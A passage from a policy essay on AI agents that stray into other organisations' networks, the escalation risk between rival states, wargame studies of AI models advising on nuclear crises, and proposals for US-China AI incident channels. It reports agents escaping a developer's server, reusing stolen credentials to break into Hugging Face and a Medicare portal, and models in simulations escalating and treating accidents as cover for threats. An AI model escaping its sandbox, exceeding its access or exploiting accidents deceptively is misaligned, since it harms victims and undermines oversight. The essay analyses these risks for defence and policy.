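But Stuxnet and NotPetya were both weapons that someone built, aimed at a target and released, and at most their extra spread was unintended. If the charges against Russia are right, the governments that blamed it for NotPetya punished a guilty party, so the case does not show how a state behaves when it is wrongly accused. Many of NotPetya's foreign victims could also see that Ukraine was the main target, whereas an organisation that is the only one a stray agent enters will naturally assume that it was the target. Investigators could analyse Stuxnet's code and establish that it was harmless to almost everyone, but a victim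 couldn't tell what an agent would have done next even if it obtained a copy of the agent's model.

The comparison overstates the risk of escalation in one respect. A developer that has had an accident can admit it, stop the agent and help with the repairs, whereas a state that has launched a covert attack has strong reasons to deny it, as Russia did.

### Access to nuclear command systems

Acton is concerned about the networks that provide early warning of an attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. He describes three ways a state could wrongly conclude that someone was attacking these networks. It could mistake spying for an attack. Malware planted in an ordinary military network could spread by accident into one with a nuclear role. Or a third party could break in, and the state could blame its main opponent.

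A stray agent could do all of this in a single intrusion. It would copy files as a spy does and use any passwords it found to enter networks whose purpose it might not understand. The victim could also mistake the company that owns it for an arm of a rival government. Acton notes that American policy, when he was writing, explicitly left open the option of a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on these systems. He adds that a government may suspect an attack even if it finds no intruder, because the best cyberattacks are hard to detect. In a crisis, operators might blame enemy hackers for a failure caused by worn-out parts, especially if they would otherwise be held responsible.

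Acton also thinks these networks are almost certainly among the most secure anywhere, although perfect security is impossible. He quotes three Russian experts, one of them a former general, who say that Russia's networks are isolated and probably not vulnerable. No AI agent is publicly known to have entered such a network. One is presumably very unlikely to do so by accident, but this is the clearest case in which an intrusion alone might frighten a nuclear power.

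Wargames give some idea of how people would react. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran the same game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose neighbour had seized control of a disputed region. In a second, more serious crisis, the neighbour invaded and prepared its nuclear forces. Schneider and colleagues randomly gave some teams a cyber weapon that could stop the neighbour launching its missiles, and told some teams that the neighbour had such a weapon.

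| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| A cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| A cyber weapon and a weakness of its own | 38% | 11% |
| A weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Teams that knew they were vulnerable did not rush to fire their missiles before losing control of them. Many of their players said the vulnerability made them more careful, partly because they doubted that their own missiles would work. Teams with the cyber weapon took greater risks. In the second crisis, 82% of teams with only the weapon used it, as did 92% of teams with both the weapon and the vulnerability. They often combined it with plans for air strikes or special forces raids on the enemy's nuclear forces. Many players considered hacking less escalatory than other attacks. Just over 30% of teams without the weapon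 included it in their plans anyway.

Some vulnerable teams gave junior commanders the authority to launch or planned to automate the launch, so that a hacked command system could not prevent retaliation. This removes a reason to fire first, but it makes an accidental launch more likely.

The percentages for nuclear use come from small groups, and 21% is probably about half a dozen teams. About 71% of the players were American, and no opponent responded to their moves. Schneider and colleagues also deliberately made the cyber weapon unrealistically powerful to test whether even an extreme one would matter.

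The games suggest watching the intruder's government as well as the victim's after an unintended intrusion. If a developer's agent strayed into a rival state's military network, the developer's government could gain access it had never planned to get. It might well tell the rival in peacetime, but in a crisis some officials would want to keep the access and use it.

### Faster intrusions and automatic defences

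Hacking has always been fast at the tactical level, while strategic decisions have been slow. Lohn lists both features among those that give cyber conflict its character, a list he takes from Healey, Jervis and a colleague. AI has widened the gap. An intrusion like the one in July takes hours, but even a quick attribution, such as the American one after the 2018 Olympics, can take two weeks. A government attacked by fast agents may have to act before it knows whose they are.

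Generous and colleagues expect governments with powerful AI to be able to make decisions in real time. That would help if governments could establish the facts equally fast, but an AI system that reads logs in minutes can still have to wait for a foreign company to respond.

Defenders can safely automate much of what they do inside their own networks. PyPI, for example, automatically removed the Anthropic agent's package. No foreign government could object to a blocked account or a changed password. Software that struck back at the source would be far more dangerous. Its designers would have to set the threshold for retaliation in advance, and it would act before anyone had asked whether the intrusion was an accident. It might also hit a bystander. If both sides had such software, a stray agent could start an overnight exchange of attacks that no official had ordered.

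There is little public evidence that any state lets software counterattack abroad without a person's approval. But the teams that automated their missiles in Schneider's games show that people under threat will give up control to make sure they can retaliate. Speed can also reduce the danger, because a defender that can remove an intruder within minutes has less to fear from taking a week to decide who sent it.

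### Asking AI models for advice

Leaders may also ask an AI model what to do about an intrusion. In one of the first experiments with models as decision-makers, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five off-the-shelf models run invented countries for a simulated fortnight, choosing from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to war. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), every model escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a game, and the escalation followed no predictable pattern. A few games ended in nuclear strikes. Those models are long out of date, so the finding is mainly of historical interest.

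Newer models have not behaved much better in games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead opposing nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when losing badly.

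Payne's game also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5–15% chance that the game would replace it with one up to three steps more extreme. The opponent saw the new action, but only the player responsible knew it was an accident. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, and the models sometimes tried to exploit their own. GPT-5.2 wrote that an accident had opened "a 'madman' window", because the other side might now think it unpredictable. Claude wrote that its accident might provide cover for deliberate nuclear threats. Such advice would be harmful after a real accident, when the intruder's government needs the victim to believe it was unintentional.

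Deadlines made GPT-5.2 far more aggressive in Payne's games. Payne scored actions on a scale up to 1,000, where 450 or more meant using nuclear weapons or worse. The median of GPT-5.2's highest scores was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. The model twice reached all-out nuclear war, both times because an accident raised a slightly lower choice to the top of the scale.

The game's rules explain much of this. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side with enough territory won. A model playing to win therefore had good reason to escalate and almost none to concede. The sample was also small, at 21 games. Each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's.

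Models recommended nuclear use much less often in a study with no game to win. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, with variations, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers. Threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. The two studies shared only one model, GPT-5.2, and asked different kinds of question, but the contrast with Payne's 95% suggests that his models were responding largely to the rules of his game.

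The models' advice was unstable, so a minister who asked once and acted on the answer would be relying partly on chance. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, with the options in random order. On escalation questions, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of these questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States.

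It is hard to say whether people would do better, because Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to human experts. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with experts in an earlier wargame about the United States and China, and Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive. All of these results come from simulations with no lives at stake. A model may advise a real government differently, and the government may ignore the advice. Models also change quickly. GPT-5.2 is already older than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the July intrusion. None of these experiments tested a model on the case that matters most here, in which a government has found a foreign AI agent in its network and the developer says it was an accident.

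### What the evidence says about each pair of parties

Little of this research applies to two developers in the same country, who can settle disputes in court and have no armed forces. The work on speed is an exception, because a company's automatic defences could also hit the wrong target. The July case is better evidence about such developers than any dataset of rival states.

If the developers are in rival countries, the incident data is more useful. Most of the 433 incidents were espionage, and a stray agent that copies files from a foreign laboratory does roughly the same thing. Governments have tolerated a lot of espionage. The argument about limited damage also applies, since copying files does not kill anyone. But the data ends in 2020, before governments began to see AI laboratories as strategic assets, so it cannot show how a government would react to a foreign agent near its most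 advanced model. The nuclear wargames become relevant only if the governments take over the dispute.

Nearly all the evidence applies when the victim is a foreign state, but its implications depend on which system the agent entered. An intrusion into a statistics portal or an ordinary ministry resembles the mild incidents in the data, and Australia's response to the Medicare case fits that pattern. Acton describes the case of an intrusion into a military network with a nuclear role. Hardly any such incidents are publicly known, so there is no reassuring record for them. If a government agency was running the agent and the victim was a rival state, the incident would be exactly the kind that Valeriano and Maness count, and the victim could fairly compare it with the others they count.

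### Why a calm record says little about a crisis

According to the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, scholars agree that a militarised crisis involves an important national stake, a heightened probability of war and time pressure. Rivals often have disputes that don't meet these conditions, and a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses warns against treating every dispute as a crisis. A dataset of everyday hacking between rivals is therefore mostly evidence about what happens outside crises.

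This fits Healey and Jervis's view that the effect of hacking depends on the political situation. In calm periods, hacking may let states compete and vent their anger without fighting, which Lohn, citing them, calls a "pressure release valve". When war seems likely, the same operations may make it more likely, because each side has a reason to disable the other's networks first.

In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, Buchanan and Cunningham write that in peacetime, political and strategic factors could cancel out any push towards force from cyber technology between China and the United States. If there is such a push, they would expect it to have an effect in a crisis over Taiwan, North Korea or the disputed islands of the East and South China Seas.

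Schneider's games show how much the situation can affect escalation. In the first crisis, 33% of all teams put their nuclear forces on alert and none used nuclear weapons. In the second, 81% went on alert and 9% used nuclear weapons. Only the danger had grown between the two crises. The players were mostly the same, and they had the same cyber weapons and weaknesses.

A long peaceful record is compatible with a high risk of war in a crisis. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the 433 recorded incidents, or about nine, happened during a serious crisis, and that each had a 5% chance of starting a war. The chance that none would start one is 0.95⁹, or about 63%, so an observer would probably see no war and could easily conclude that hacking was safe.

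A government can tell its spies to limit their activity during a crisis, but a developer runs hacking tests on its own schedule, and its engineers may not know that a distant government has just put its forces on alert. The Solar Sunrise intrusions also coincided with a crisis in which the intruders had no part.

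## Government channels for reporting AI incidents

A government that finds a foreign AI agent in its network can call the other government to ask about it, but only if someone there answers. An incident channel, or hotline, is a standing line with named contacts and agreed procedures for such calls. Rival states have been setting up hotlines since 1963, mainly because of nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set one up for AI incidents, but by early December neither country had said publicly that it was working.

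### Cold War precedents

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its reports home by commercial telegram. Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin later recalled hoping that the messenger would go straight to the telegraph office and not stop to chat with a girl (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963. It carried written messages rather than phone calls, which are easier to mishear and give leaders less time to think. Operators at each end tested it every hour.

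On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, which Israel said it had mistaken for an Egyptian vessel. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American warplanes were flying towards the ship only to investigate. A government whose developer has lost control of an AI agent would similarly need to explain that something that looks hostile is innocent. However, Johnson knew about the flight before the Soviets could misread it, whereas a developer often does not know where its agent is.

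A 1971 agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war added a duty to report incidents, which had not been part of the hotline arrangement. Each side must immediately tell the other about any accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Each must also report any signs of interference with its missile warning systems, and may ask the other for information.

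Much of this would suit incidents involving AI agents. A government has to report an unexplained incident before it has finished investigating. The duty to report depends on the risk of war rather than the damage done. A government that sees something alarming can also raise it first, without waiting for the other side to admit responsibility.

American and Soviet warships often harassed one another in the 1960s, and some collided. In the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the two governments promised that their ships would keep a safe distance, signal their manoeuvres and not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at passing vessels. Their navies exchanged information about collisions through naval attachés and met each year to review incidents. Naval officers ran these meetings, which continued through most of the tension of the early 1980s. A similar review would be useful after an AI intrusion,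 because the developer will probably need to correct its account for weeks, as OpenAI did.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in 1988, are offices in Washington and Moscow that exchange written notices around the clock. Most of these notices have been routine. Under the New START arms treaty, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 between 2011 and early 2023, about six a day, until Russia suspended its participation. Staff who handle messages every day know how the equipment works and whom to wake, and they find out when a line is broken.

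In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin extended this system to hacking. The two countries' computer emergency teams were to exchange technical data on malware, and the centres were to carry urgent questions about cyber incidents of national concern. A new voice line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official of Russia's Security Council. The Obama administration reportedly first used the centres for a cyber matter in October 2016, to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. That message accused Russia of interference it had no reason to admit. The 2013 arrangement is the precedent closest in subject to an AI channel, but neither country is publicly known to have used it to clear up an accident.

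### Lines between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries since 2008. Karson and Koh's proposal *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* describes how these lines have failed. It comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group.

In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said it had picked the wrong building because of faulty maps. It apologised and later paid compensation, but many people in China still believe the bombing was deliberate. Calls on the hotline went unanswered after the bombing. Calls also went unanswered in April 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island and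 the Chinese pilot died.

The defence line has worked little better. According to Karson and Koh, China left it unused in 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and again in 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States. A call requires 48 hours' notice, about four times as long as OpenAI's agents needed to take over much of Hugging Face's system in July.

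The two militaries also discuss incidents under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, which provides for regular meetings about safety at sea and in the air. Unlike the 1972 agreement, it did not set rules of conduct. The two sides held a special meeting in September 2001 to discuss the Hainan collision. China cancelled the meetings in August 2022 in protest at Pelosi's visit, and they resumed in April 2024.

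The hotlines have sometimes worked. Ruhl reports that American officials used the defence line in 2020 after learning that the Chinese military seriously feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, reportedly promised his counterpart that he would call before any attack. Ruhl cautions that it is hard to tell how much hotlines help, since most of the messages are secret and nobody can know how a crisis would have gone without a hotline.

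A government that finds a foreign agent in its network would be the injured party, as China was in the 1999 Belgrade case. The United States had a line and an explanation then but could not get China to listen, because China was showing its anger by leaving the telephone unanswered. This makes Belgrade a more worrying guide than the 2020 case, in which the United States was reassuring a worried China.

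### Proposals for an AI channel

Ruhl, who manages a fund that works on global catastrophic risks, proposed an AI hotline between the US and China two years before the 2026 intrusions. The two governments could set up a new line or agree to discuss AI on the lines they already have. In one of his examples, an American drone malfunctions in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell China that the drone's actions were unintended. In another, an advanced AI system built in a third country starts behaving strangely and tries to get into critical infrastructure, and China, which has noticed, has only minutes to call Washington.

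He also suggests an agreement, modelled on the one from 1971, under which each government would report AI accidents. Each government could also give notice of large training runs and new military systems that use AI, much as the 1971 agreement requires notice of some missile launches. These notices would be much harder to obtain than accident reports, because a government would have to tell its main rival what it was building and when.

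Karson and Koh published a narrower proposal in July 2026, a voluntary channel between the two countries for urgent, factual information about AI incidents. The channel would cover malfunctions, loss of control, misuse by criminals or terrorists, theft by third parties and unintended effects across borders. The countries would not use it to argue about blame or exchange intelligence, and other mechanisms would deal with clearly adversarial incidents attributed to a state. Regular exchanges outside emergencies would keep the channel in working order.

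Karson and Koh would put the channel in civilian agencies because military contacts often suffer first when relations worsen. On the American side, the State Department could lead, since it already runs the country's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with AI developers, would supply the technical knowledge. On the Chinese side, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's leading AI regulator. Karson and Koh also consider letting the regulator lead, which would put the calls closer to people who understand them.

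A three-tier framework would govern when the two sides use the channel and what happens in each case. It draws on distinctions that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, makes between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. The distinctions are useful because these activities require different things of a government, which can share general lessons without urgency, has to report an incident quickly, and can help with the response only if it is prepared to work with its rival.

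*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a September 2026 IAPS report by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing forum to accompany the hotline. There, the two countries would agree on definitions, exchange information regularly, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The forum would be modelled on the maritime consultations, with a coordinating group and several subgroups that would include technical officials and people from industry. Unlike the July proposal, it would include both military and civilian cybersecurity representatives. Godek and Elmgren also want the existing defence channels to cover military AI in the physical world, such as drones.

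The two IAPS proposals fit together reasonably well, since the forum could agree on the definitions the line needs, and the line would give the forum a way to reach people at night. But the July proposal counts an event as an incident only if it threatens lives or property so seriously that it calls for an urgent, large-scale response. That would exclude nearly every case of 2026. The Medicare break-in fell far short of that threshold, and even the Hugging Face intrusion, the most serious known case, needed no large-scale response from anyone outside the companies involved.

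That threshold would make sense if the channel were only meant to limit damage, but an intrusion between rivals can be dangerous simply because the victim misunderstands it, even if the agent took very little. The 1971 test, which asks whether an incident could create a risk of war, would work better. It would cover an agent that copied three files from a missile laboratory, but not one that caused an expensive failure at a supermarket.

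### Chinese views

Chinese officials have supported talks about AI in general terms. In May 2026 a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China and the United States, as leading AI powers, needed to work together on developing and governing the technology, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), he said China was willing to keep talking to the United States but stressed the central role of the United Nations. China may not want other countries to think that it and the United States are settling the rules between themselves, although a line between the two governments does not conflict with a role for the UN.

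Xiao Qian, who helps to run an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, favours practical cooperation alongside competition. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao calls it remarkable that China and the United States went more than two years without an official AI dialogue while incidents were multiplying. The previous meeting had been in Geneva in May 2024. Ruhl also cites Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, who pointed to the 1972 naval agreement as a model for managing the rivalry.

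China has its own reasons to want warnings. According to Karson and Koh, President Xi Jinping has called for systems to monitor technology and respond to emergencies, and has singled out loss of control as a concern. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics.

Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China treated the earlier talks largely as part of the effort to stabilise relations, somewhat like past climate talks, while the United States was more concerned with national security and managing the technology's risks. If Beijing does regard AI talks partly as a sign of good relations, it will be tempted to suspend them when relations worsen, which is when an incident channel matters most.

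### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to hold talks on AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out American controls on chip exports and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. In Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), Bessent described an emergency line and named runaway agents among the main risks.

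Another kind of AI accident may have increased interest in a hotline. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary that relies on a CNN report of 18 September, describes an incident in the spring. An American military analyst used a chatbot to examine intelligence about a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. Special forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The connection to the New York talks, which began two days after the CNN report, is Huxiu's guess, and neither government has made it. A hotline would have been little use while the forces were preparing to board, because the Americans believed the chatbot's output.

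Both governments announced the agreement at the end of Xi's visit to Washington later that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House wrote that the countries had agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and the Chinese version has "AI" instead of "SI". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence. Both texts also mention a dialogue on risks and benefits. The next exchange is in November according to China and "by November" according to the White House.

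The difference in wording is probably harmless, but a government could use it as an excuse not to report an incident. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was looking up spending figures, and few people would call that superintelligence.

The texts do not define an incident or specify who would answer the line or what either side would do after a call. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that the two governments also agreed at the summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, and described the Chinese statement as light on details.

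In New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected both countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he again mentioned a direct channel for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents. It adds that Trump was reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

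Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), the official Chinese account, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump spoke of more cooperation on superintelligence. They also agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations. The account does not mention the incident channel.

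Bessent also didn't mention it the next day, when he listed the trip's main achievements. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would be a useful restraint on automatic retaliation if both sides kept to it. But neither side has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen pointed out on 28 November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The agreement also doesn't cover a company's agents, which are not part of any military operation.

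### Whether the channel is operating

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported on 17 November that public documents did not name the staff of the U.S.-China channel for AI alerts, define a reportable incident or set out what should follow an alert. Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting did not provide these details either. The governments may have settled some of them privately, and some secrecy about a hotline is normal. But the channel would be of little use to developers and victims unless they knew what number to call and what kind of event to report.

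Bessent has spoken for the American side throughout, probably because the idea came out of the trade talks he leads. His department has little to do with testing AI models, so he would have to rely on CAISI or the intelligence agencies to explain a technical message. Huxiu reported that China had not said who would take its calls, and that the two sides had not agreed on who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. China did not want the United States to define the threshold alone, which is reasonable because each government would prefer a definition that obliges the other to report more.

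Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Officials could treat the meeting as a deadline, although trade will probably take up most of it.

### The July intrusion as an incident between rivals

The dates of the Hugging Face intrusion can be used to illustrate what such a channel could do. This hypothetical assumes that OpenAI and Hugging Face are in rival countries with a working channel between their governments, that each company talks freely to its own government, and that everything else happens as it did in July.

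| Date | What the developer knew | What its government could have reported | What the victim's government could have asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July | Agents had taken over an internal server; in May some had reached the internet | That some agents might get out, with no victim to name | Nothing, since the intrusion had not begun |
| 11–13 July | Nothing about Hugging Face | Nothing | Whether the AI intruder belonged to anyone in the other country |
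| 16–17 July | That Hugging Face had suffered a break-in, but not by whom | Nothing | The same question, with any account and network names found so far |
| 19 July | Its agents were behaving oddly on its own network | That it was investigating a problem | The same |
| 20 July | Its agents' files contained Hugging Face credentials | A full warning | Whether further details matched |

A developer can only warn others about an incident it has noticed, so a channel that carried only warnings from the developer's side would have carried its first useful message on 20 July. That was a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out and four days after it had announced the break-in. If the governments had used the defence line, which requires 48 hours' notice, the call would have taken place on 22 July, a day after OpenAI's public announcement.

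The channel would still have been useful on 20 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face easily because Hugging Face was an American company it already did business with. A developer in a rival country might not know whom it could trust with an admission of what had happened. The channel would give it an official route and make a failure to report harder to excuse afterwards.

An inquiry from the victim's side could have saved more time. OpenAI found the stolen credentials within about a day of starting to look. If a government had asked on 16 July whether any developer had lost track of any agents, and the developers had searched their records at once, the answer might have arrived by the 17th or 18th. If Hugging Face had asked for help on the 13th, it might have come several days earlier. Someone would have had to pass the question to every developer in the country, make sure they searched properly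 and keep the details confidential. CAISI has agreements with the leading American developers, but they cover testing models before release.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew of the intrusion for at least 29 days before it told the Australian agency. A direct channel between the American and Australian governments would have carried no warning during that time unless OpenAI had told Washington. Karson and Koh concede that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both the United States and China, but argue that the two governments should start setting up a channel without waiting for it, because that will take time as well. They are right that the work can go on in parallel, but until developers have to report such events, governments will be able to share only what developers choose to tell them.

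In most of the other known cases, the developer or an outsider discovered the intrusion before the victim did. A channel would work well in those cases, because an early confession is the most convincing evidence that an intrusion was an accident. A crisis is most likely when the victim notices first, as in July, and a channel then helps mainly if the victim is willing to ask about the intrusion.

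### When the victim must classify the incident first

Karson and Koh's proposal would send clearly adversarial incidents attributed to a state through other mechanisms. This would keep the channel out of arguments about espionage, which would soon make it unusable. But a victim often cannot tell an accident from an attack until it has talked to the developer, so it would have to guess which one had happened to decide whether it could use the channel to ask.

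On 16 July, Hugging Face believed that a hostile operator was behind the intrusion. If it had suspected a rival state, its government would probably have given the matter to the intelligence services instead of raising it through the AI channel. The services would then have looked for evidence of an attack, and the people who could have explained the accident would not have heard about it.

Karson and Koh exclude only "clearly" adversarial incidents, so a doubtful one might qualify. An official would still have to decide that the incident was doubtful, perhaps while a minister insisted that it was obviously adversarial. The official might also worry that using a line meant for accidents would look like conceding that the intrusion was an accident, which could weaken the country's position if it turned out to be an attack.

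The 1971 agreement avoids most of this by covering unexplained incidents and letting either side ask for information. An AI channel could do the same, with a rule that asking for information does not count as accusing or excusing the other side. The victim's government would then report the facts, such as when the agent arrived and which machines it used, and wait for a reply before classifying the incident. It could still expel the agent and prepare a response in the meantime.

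A factual question may still sound like an accusation, particularly between governments that already accuse each other. In the CNBC interview where he praised the agreement on military AI, Bessent also said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. A Chinese official who received a question from the US government about an intrusion would find it hard to read as neutral.

### Objections to the channel

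The most serious objection is that China will stop answering during disputes, as it has before. Karson and Koh reply that a civilian channel should be less vulnerable to this than a military one, and that neither side will want to lose a channel that protects it. The first point has limited support. When China cancelled military talks over Pelosi's visit in 2022, it also suspended civilian cooperation on climate change, drugs and cross-border crime, and it might well have suspended a civilian AI channel too.

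Recent events are more encouraging. On 8 September, according to Huxiu, three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models by training on their output, but China continued the talks. The US Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, and the leaders still met. However, these disputes were about trade and technology, at a time when both leaders wanted good relations, so they do not show that the line would survive a collision at sea or a crisis over Taiwan. Routine messages might help, since it is easier to ignore an emergency call than to stop a daily exchange that both sides use. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, make a similar case in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026).

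A further risk is false reassurance. A government may assume that if an intrusion were an accident, the other side would have used the channel to say so. In the earlier worked example, a government was 56% sure that the intrusion was deliberate (odds of 1.29 to 1). The developer's silence raised this only to 64%, because just 30% of innocent developers, and 2% of guilty ones, would have confessed before discovery. If the government now thinks that the channel has raised the share of innocent developers who confess to 80%, the same silence counts for much more:

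1.29 × (0.98 ÷ 0.20) ≈ 6.3, which is a belief of 6.3 ÷ 7.3 ≈ 86%

But most innocent developers stay silent because they have not noticed anything, and the channel does not change that. If the share who report is in fact still 30%, the government should be 64% sure that the intrusion was deliberate, but it is 86% sure because it overestimates that share. A government that retaliates at 75% would then attack because it received no call. Officials at both ends therefore need to know how slowly developers have discovered their own agents' intrusions. In 2026, OpenAI took about a week to discover one and nearly two months to discover another.

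An attacker could also use the channel to falsely claim that a deliberate attack was an accident. Using an official channel would not make the claim more believable, although a government that lied this way would risk having its later warnings ignored.

Both sides will also worry about revealing weaknesses. If a government reports that one of its developers has lost control of an agent, its rival learns that the developer's containment failed, and perhaps how capable its unreleased model is. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes, though he warns that distrust could delay even that. A short first notice might give only the time, the affected systems, the addresses the agent used and whether it has stopped. The victim could then replace its passwords without learning the model's name or the agent's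 method. But it would probably want more information before believing that the intrusion was an accident, so withholding details to protect the developer also makes the explanation less convincing.

A victim that asks another government about an intruder also reveals information. If the other government is spying, it learns that its operation has been found and how much of it has been seen. The victim might prefer to watch the intruder quietly for a few weeks. If it does ask, it can reveal less by describing only part of what it found, then check the reply against the rest. Partial disclosure would work better for an ordinary ministry than for a military network, where officials may refuse to admit to a rival that anyone got in.

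Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as summarised by EconoTimes, that the two countries still have no shared criteria for when to notify each other of an incident and no common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could still misread a technical event as an attack. They could settle much of this by reviewing the known cases of 2026 together and deciding which ones they would have reported. Those cases are already public, so neither government would have to reveal a secret.

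## Notification between AI developers

Governments can pass on only what developers tell them, so a warning usually arrives sooner if the developer contacts the victim directly, as OpenAI did when it called Hugging Face on 20 July. Developers already have several ways to reach one another and the owners of other systems, but nobody designed them for incidents involving stray agents.

### What links developers today

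The most basic channel is a security contact, an address where outsiders can report a problem. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July gave one for people who thought they were affected or had a security concern. Another developer can use such an address to report anything, including an unintended intrusion. But urgent reports arrive in the same inbox as everything else, which is how OpenAI's email about the Medicare break-in went unread for nearly 36 hours.

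Developers report software flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately and withholds the details while the maker fixes the flaw. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* applies this practice to flaws the company finds in open-source and commercial software. The company's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* sets no strict deadline for publication and lets it inform national cyber agencies as well as the maker. The practice worked well for JFrog's package server, through which the July agents got out. Willison notes that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI staff with finding eight vulnerabilities.

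A report of this kind goes to the maker of the faulty software, who may not be the victim. Telling JFrog about the flaws in its server did not warn Hugging Face, whose machines the agents broke into. In the Medicare case, OpenAI did write to the victim, but as if reporting an ordinary flaw.

A victim that wants to reach OpenAI faces a similar mismatch. OpenAI's policy on cataloguing flaws in its own products sets a target of acknowledging reports within three business days. The policy excludes problems with how OpenAI's models behave, which people should report through other channels. A victim with an OpenAI agent in its network would have to decide which kind of problem it had. Even if the policy applied, three business days is a long time to wait for an acknowledgement during an intrusion.

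The Frontier Model Forum runs the closest thing to a private network between leading developers. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share safety information, and the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes how the arrangement works. The six companies in the pilot are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, threats of unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as offensive hacking and autonomy. Recipients may use this information only for listed safety and security purposes.

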